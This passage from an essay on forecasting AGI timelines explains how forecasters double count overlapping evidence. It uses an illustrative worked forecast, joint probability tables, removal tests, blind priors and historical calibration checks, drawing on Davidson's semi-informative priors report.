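Raising a fact's likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1 doesn't work if the fact becomes more informative, or points the other way, once the forecaster accounts for what her prior already contains. The method also fails if she applies one power to many facts without checking how they overlap with each other. Ten reports of the same trend, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply her odds by 243 even at a power of 0.5. If they all repeat the same information, the right factor is at most 3.

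### A forecast worked through

In this example, a forecaster starts from Davidson's calendar-year estimate of a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The likelihood ratios below are invented and the estimate dates from 2021, so the result is not a current forecast.

She first adjusts for AI research having grown more than a typical field, which raises the estimate to 8% and roughly doubles the odds. She adds research growth to the list of facts her prior now includes.

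Next, she considers capability results, which Davidson's list excludes. She judges that, even for a field growing as fast as AI, they are three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. This raises her probability of AGI by 2036 to 21%.

Finally, she reads an optimistic expert survey that would have a likelihood ratio of 2 if it were her only evidence. But the respondents had seen the same capability results, and her prior already reflects the experts' view that AGI is feasible. She judges that only a fifth of the survey's weight is new, so she uses a likelihood ratio of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Her final estimate is 23%.

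A less careful forecaster with the same facts reaches 8%, then doubles the odds again because AI is attracting researchers unusually quickly, and later counts the survey in full.

| Step | Careful forecast | Careless forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Research growth beyond a typical field's | 8% | 8% |
| The same growth again | 8% | 15% |
| Capability results, ratio of 3 | 21% | 34% |
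| Expert survey | 23% | 51% |

Either mistake alone would have distorted the forecast considerably. Counting the growth twice but discounting the survey gives 37%, and counting the growth once but giving the survey full weight gives 34%.

This layout makes the repeated growth factor easy to spot. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes AuditForecast, a forecasting system with a similar layout that starts from a base probability and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each factor. Its derivation requires the factors to be conditionally independent given the outcome. The survey violates that condition here, and a reader could not tell this from a column of separate factors.

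The careful forecast is also less certain than a single figure of 23% suggests. If between none and half of the survey's weight is new, the final estimate is between 21% and 27%. If the comparison fields grew at 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, the estimate is 5.1% before the capability results and 16% after them. If her prior already reflected half the weight of the capability results, the final estimate is 15%. The survey matters least of the three, although its overlap is the easiest to notice. Combining the assumptions that give the lowest estimates produces 9%, and combining those that give the highest produces 27%.

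### One model for all the evidence

The forecaster can estimate how likely the facts are together instead of adjusting for them one at a time. For the capability results and the survey, she could imagine 1,000 worlds in which AGI arrives by 2036 and 1,000 in which it doesn't, then sort the worlds in each group by what she would observe. These numbers are invented to match the worked forecast.

| Results and survey | AGI by 2036 | No AGI by 2036 |
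|---|---|---|
| Strong results, optimistic survey | 552 | 160 |
| Strong results, other survey | 48 | 40 |
| Weak results, optimistic survey | 120 | 176 |
| Weak results, other survey | 280 | 624 |

Strong results occur in 600 worlds of the first group and 200 of the second, a ratio of 3. The survey is optimistic in 672 worlds of the first group and 336 of the second, a ratio of 2. Multiplying these ratios would give 6, but the two facts occur together in 552 worlds of the first group and 160 of the second, a ratio of only 3.45. Updating the 8% once, by multiplying its odds by 3.45, gives 23%.

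A joint model accounts for overlap that a list of separate factors misses, and it can also handle facts that strengthen or reverse each other. The forecaster has to state the inputs, though this doesn't make them more reliable. A critic could then ask why experts would be optimistic in 160 of the 200 worlds where results are strong but AGI doesn't arrive. That question is easier to argue about than whether a fifth of the survey is new.

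The table doubles with each yes-or-no fact added, so ten facts need 1,024 rows. In practice the forecaster would have to group facts that share a cause and model each group separately, which risks missing overlap between groups. Davidson's weighted set of models is also a joint model, but it updates only on the failure to develop AGI. If the forecaster distrusts one part of a larger joint model, she can reduce that part's influence by raising its likelihood to a fractional power and count the rest in full, as in *Semi-Modular Inference*.

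### Removing one factor at a time

A forecaster can check a finished forecast for double counting by removing one fact and recalculating. If research growth is supposed to double the odds, removing it should halve them. Removing it from the careful forecast does halve the odds, lowering the probability from 23% to 13%. Removing it everywhere it was used in the careless forecast lowers the probability from 51% to 21%, which divides the odds by about four and shows that growth was counted twice.

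The test works only if she removes the fact everywhere. If she deleted only one line from the careless table, the odds would halve as expected, but the other copy would remain. The hardest copy to find is one that influenced the choice of reference class, because removing it means choosing the class again.

When facts overlap, removing them one at a time can also understate their importance. Dropping the survey lowers the careful forecast only from 23% to 21%, which makes the survey seem almost worthless. If the forecaster drops the capability results instead, she should restore the survey to its full ratio of 2, which gives 15%. Leaving the ratio at 1.15 would give 9%, because she would still be discounting the survey for results she had removed. She should therefore remove related facts together as well as one at a time.

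The effect of changing one input also depends on the values of the others. Davidson first varied his inputs one at a time, starting from Laplace's rule, which gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raised the forecast for 2036 from 20% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same change raised it only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Davidson warned that the numbers in his first test were untrustworthy and repeated the analysis after narrowing the range of first-trial probabilities.

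In the dispute over AI 2027, the critic who alleged double counting argued that the forecasters should have published removal tests. Lifland agreed that an ideal version would have had more of them, but said they would have taken much longer and that he expected similar conclusions. The critic had run some of the tests himself and disagreed. Removing a factor from existing code usually takes little work compared with building the model, so the critic had a good case for at least testing the two assumptions about acceleration.

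### Priors from people who haven't seen the evidence

All of these methods require forecasters to set aside recent evidence they already know, which people do badly. In psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, participants read accounts of historical events. Those who were told how an event ended gave that ending a higher probability than those who weren't, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. This tendency is called hindsight bias.

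An AI forecaster who imagines herself in 1956 or 2015 faces much the same task. She doesn't know whether AGI will arrive by 2036, but she knows about the progress made since the year she is imagining, and it probably seems more predictable to her than it would have at the time. If so, she will set her imagined prior too high and then count the same progress again when she updates.

Davidson knew about a colleague's forecast as well as the progress in AI. In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Davidson chose 2036 partly to allow comparison with that forecast, and Karnofsky commented on the report. Davidson's central estimate of 8% is below Karnofsky's figure, and nothing suggests that he aimed to match it. But he also says he used his judgment of reasonable answers to constrain the inputs, and he already knew Karnofsky's answer.

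The alternative is to ask someone who lacks the information. Every suitable person in 2026 knows about AI, so the forecaster would have to disguise the question. She could describe a field by its age, size, growth and the ambition of its goal, and ask a historian of technology how likely such a field is to succeed within sixteen years. She should finalize the description before she sees any answers.

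Suppose the historian's answer corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/400, while the forecaster had chosen 1/300. The historian's figure gives a 3.3% chance of AGI by 2036 and the forecaster's gives 4.2%, so her odds are about 1.3 times the historian's. If that difference comes from capability results she was trying to ignore, she should reduce the likelihood ratio for those results from 3 to about 2.3. Adopting the historian's prior and keeping the ratio at 3 would give the same result.

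The difference might have another cause, such as the historian knowing less about computing or more about failed projects. We can't tell which from one historian's opinion, and asking several would give a better idea of how much such estimates vary. The forecaster's knowledge can also still influence a blind prior, because she writes the description and her choice of features can reveal what she thinks is important.

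The experimental evidence favours withholding information over asking people to disregard it. It also gives some support to written lists, since Enke and Zimmermann's participants did better once something drew their attention to the overlap. However, those participants could work out exactly which numbers overlapped, which no one forecasting AI can do.

### Tests on past technologies

The most direct test would be to apply a forecasting method to technologies whose outcomes are now known. Davidson suggests listing what people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century and checking whether his method would have given well-calibrated forecasts, but he leaves this for future research.

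To test for double counting, someone could forecast each technology twice, once with a discount for overlapping evidence and once without. If the forecasts for each of 20 technologies were 23% with the discount and 51% without it, as in the worked forecast, the expected number of successes would be four or five with the discount and about ten without it. If 51% were right and the outcomes were independent, the chance of five or fewer successes would be about 2%, so a modest historical study could detect an error of that size. Telling 23% from 21% would take well over a thousand technologies, so this test can't determine the right discount for a single survey.

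The choice of technologies could spoil the result, because people compiling the list today will remember aeroplanes and antibiotics more readily than projects that came to nothing. They should therefore work from documents written in 1920. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a related problem with tests of AI forecasters. Questions on forecasting platforms tend to cover what competitive forecasters find interesting, and restricting a test to questions that resolve in time can distort the sample further. Leaving out every project that is still unfinished could distort a study of old technologies in the same way.

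The tester must also set the inputs without knowing the outcomes. Davidson argues that his method wouldn't give absurdly high probabilities for turning lead into gold, because one would choose an earlier start date and perhaps a much higher initial probability that it is impossible. Those choices are sensible but easy to make for alchemy, because everyone knows how it turned out. A tester who could choose inputs with that knowledge could make almost any method look well calibrated.

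Davidson uses a rougher check that needs no history. He supposes that scientists are currently trying to build ten transformative technologies, and asks how many would arrive within a decade if each had the same first-trial probability as AGI. He expects fewer than 0.5, which implies a probability below 1/100. Expecting fewer than 0.25 would imply a probability below 1/300, his central estimate. He has very little confidence in the exact numbers, because he finds this kind of argument hard to make cleanly. The check could show that a prior is too high, but the forecaster would still have to find out whether double counting was the reason.
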